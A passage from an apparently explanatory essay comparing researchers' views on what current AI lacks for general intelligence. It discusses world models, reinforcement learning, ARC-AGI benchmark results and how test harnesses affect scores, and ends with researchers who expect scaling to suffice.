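| Li | Spatial intelligence | Generative models of 3D worlds | A text-centred model that handles unfamiliar spaces as well as people |
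| Sutskever | Generalisation from little practice | Learning on the job, by an unpublished method | Current training methods that produce expertise from 100 hours of practice |
| Karpathy | Continual learning, and reasoning separate from memorised facts | A small core that looks facts up | An agent that works like a lasting employee without new learning methods |
| LeCun | A world model learned from the senses | JEPA and planning | A token predictor that learns unfamiliar chores as fast as a ten-year-old |

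### Where the remedies conflict

LeCun has long compared intelligence to a cake in which self-supervised learning is the bulk and reinforcement learning only the cherry. He argues that a reward gives a system very little information, perhaps one number after thousands of actions, whereas every frame of a video gives it something to predict. His 2024 lecture slides advise using reinforcement learning only when a plan fails, to correct the world model or the cost function. He believes that "if we can do video, we can do everything" (Manyika and LeCun).

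Sutton starts from action instead. He argues that watching can't be enough, because no one teaches a child by example which muscles to twitch. If he is right, a JEPA trained on a million hours of video would still lack the most important kind of data. The V-JEPA 2 results partly support both sides. The model needed few robot recordings after its training on video, which suggests that a system can learn most of what it needs by watching. But those recordings contained actions, and the robot it controlled was still poor at grasping a box.

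Sutton's main criticism of language models, that they don't change their weights while they work, also applies to LeCun's robot model, V-JEPA 2. But V-JEPA 2 does learn a model and then plan with it, which Sutton told Sequoia Capital no system in the field does. Javed's narrower claim, that no system does this with abstractions it discovered itself, is easier to defend. *H-JEPA* comes close to being a counterexample, since its upper levels learned which details of a robot to ignore.

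Karpathy rejects part of Sutton's view because a newborn zebra can run within minutes of birth, too soon to have learned by trial and error. Evolution supplied most of the ability, and Karpathy regards pretraining on the internet as a crude substitute for evolution. He also harshly criticizes current reinforcement learning because, when an attempt succeeds, the method reinforces even the mistakes made before reaching the answer. Sutton could accept that criticism and still insist that experience is the right source of data.

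The zebra example supports Marcus, who wants more built-in structure, over LeCun, who wants systems to learn it. The two are closer in practice than their public exchanges suggest. LeCun's convolutional networks and his 2022 design both contain some built-in structure. Marcus complained in his open letter that LeCun tends to dismiss his ideas and later adopt them, then added, "We should be allies." They disagree mainly about whether someone must design the symbols. Sutton sides with LeCun on this, although he told Sequoia Capital that prior knowledge and learning should complement each other.

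Li's approach conflicts with LeCun's more directly. World Labs generates whole scenes, including the carpet textures that LeCun says a system should not waste effort predicting. The disagreement is partly about purpose. A film-maker needs the carpet, and a generator can invent a plausible one and keep it consistent as the camera moves, whereas a robot crossing the room only needs to know where the floor is. LeCun has the better evidence so far for the robot's task, since V-JEPA 2 evaluated possible actions with far less computation than a video generator did. Li could answer this strongly if a generative model planned as well with a similar amount of computation, perhaps because a full three-dimensional scene preserves something that an abstract representation discards.

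### ARC-AGI, a bar that a skeptic set

Unlike most critics, Chollet published a test, ARC-AGI. Each puzzle in its first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be, for example, that every blue shape falls to the bottom of the grid and turns red. People need no special knowledge to solve such puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two testers scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of the first version, and that at least two untrained members of the public solved each task in the second.

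Chollet revised his view of the models in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 did well on the first version of his ARC-AGI benchmark. He called the result a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks, though not AGI. In a 2025 post that Willison reproduces, he described that version as the most basic possible test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. He considered a model that failed it almost totally unable to adapt, and took a pass to show only that the ability was above zero.

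ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the benchmark, at first seemed to restore the gap between people and models. OpenAI's o3 scored 3%, compared with 60% for the average person (*OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*). Less than a year later, Google reported a score of 84.6% for Gemini 3 Deep Think.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what the goal is. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score depends on the number of actions, compared with the second-best of ten first-time players:

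score for a level = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

A model that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. A low score can therefore mean that a model solved a level but took many more actions than the person. Chollet said at the time that any rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*.

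| Date | System | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 | ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | ARC-AGI-2 | 84.6% |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the best at launch | ARC-AGI-3, official test | 0.37% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 7.8% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

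A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as many reports did, because the conditions differed. OpenAI had already argued for the change in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With its reasoning retained, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official test.

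Memory seems to explain most of the gap between Astra's two scores. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none", far above its best result with the Standard harness. People keep their train of thought between moves, so letting a model do the same is reasonable, though it makes comparisons between companies harder. Letting a model keep its train of thought is also quite different from giving it a harness built for a particular game. With a game-specific harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder.

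ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, with the Provider Adapter, used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded, acknowledged that it had expected people to remain more efficient and that they had not. It called Astra a "step-function change" but said it was not claiming the model is AGI, because the games are deterministic and have fixed goals. It also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, which Astra did not fully do. Chollet reviewed the post before publication but did not write it.

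Astra's method of play matters as much to the dispute as its score. It wrote itself notes in an invented shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", to record the game's rules and its next moves. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a maze solver, added combat rules and a model of moving patrols, and used another program to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize (2026) gave its first milestone prize to a small open language model that also played by writing and running Python.

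Marcus can point to the symbols and Chollet to the programs as support for their view of what reasoning requires. But a neural network wrote both, and nobody had built the rules of these games into it, which weakens the case that language models can't supply what reasoning requires. Astra also built a working model of each game and planned with it, though the games use neat grids rather than the noisy world LeCun has in mind.

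ARC Prize says it aims to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, so it is consistent for it to plan further tests and replace any that no longer show a gap. Critics could still accuse the skeptics of changing the standard indefinitely. The skeptics' view would stop being persuasive if each new test showed a gap for only a few months, and ARC-AGI-3 showed one for about six.

### Researchers who expect scaling to be enough

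Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, defended language models against LeCun in a debate hosted by the arts centre Pioneer Works (*Deep Thoughts of Artificial Minds*). According to The Decoder, Brown compared training to evolution. Natural selection selects only for reproductive success, yet it produced eyes and brains. He argued that training a network only to predict the next token could also produce complex abilities, given enough scale. He cited models that solve Mathematical Olympiad problems absent from their training data, and research that found arithmetic circuits in networks nobody had programmed to calculate. He saw no sign that progress was levelling off.

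LeCun replied with his usual contrast between finite text and the continuous physical world, and pointed out that no robot could clear a dinner table. The two were largely arguing from different evidence. Brown's evidence shows that a simple training objective doesn't limit a system to simple abilities, which is a good answer to the claim that a next-token predictor can't reason, but it doesn't show that those abilities extend to physical tasks like clearing a table. The comparison with evolution also has a gap that Sutton would notice, since the results of an organism's actions determine whether it survives, while a network in pretraining only learns to match text.

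Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is more confident. R&D World quotes him as putting progress toward AGI at "70 to 80%" and expecting to reach it within a couple of years. At Astra's launch in September, he suggested that people may later date the creation of AGI to about that time, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. He has an obvious commercial interest. The AGI he described to R&D World covers intellectual tasks on a computer, so he could be right about that even if LeCun is right about systems that also match people at physical work.

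Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, thinks the two sides are closer than they sound. In *The Man Who Can't Be Moved*, Ojha reports Brown's view that most researchers expect the current approach to have enormous economic effects, but also think AGI needs further breakthroughs, which will probably come within 5 to 20 years. Ojha adds that Sutskever's doubts met with curiosity, whereas LeCun's had met with ridicule.

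Patel accepts much of Sutton's diagnosis but rejects the phrase "dead end". In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described imitation as reinforcement learning with episodes one token long, so the two methods differ in degree and imitation can prepare a model for reinforcement learning. He said that fossil fuels are not renewable, but that doesn't mean civilisation took a wrong turn by using them. He expects language models to reach AGI first and then build successors that learn from experience, as Sutton wants. If that happens, the skeptics could be right that language models lack something essential but wrong to call them a dead end, because the models would have helped to find what was missing.
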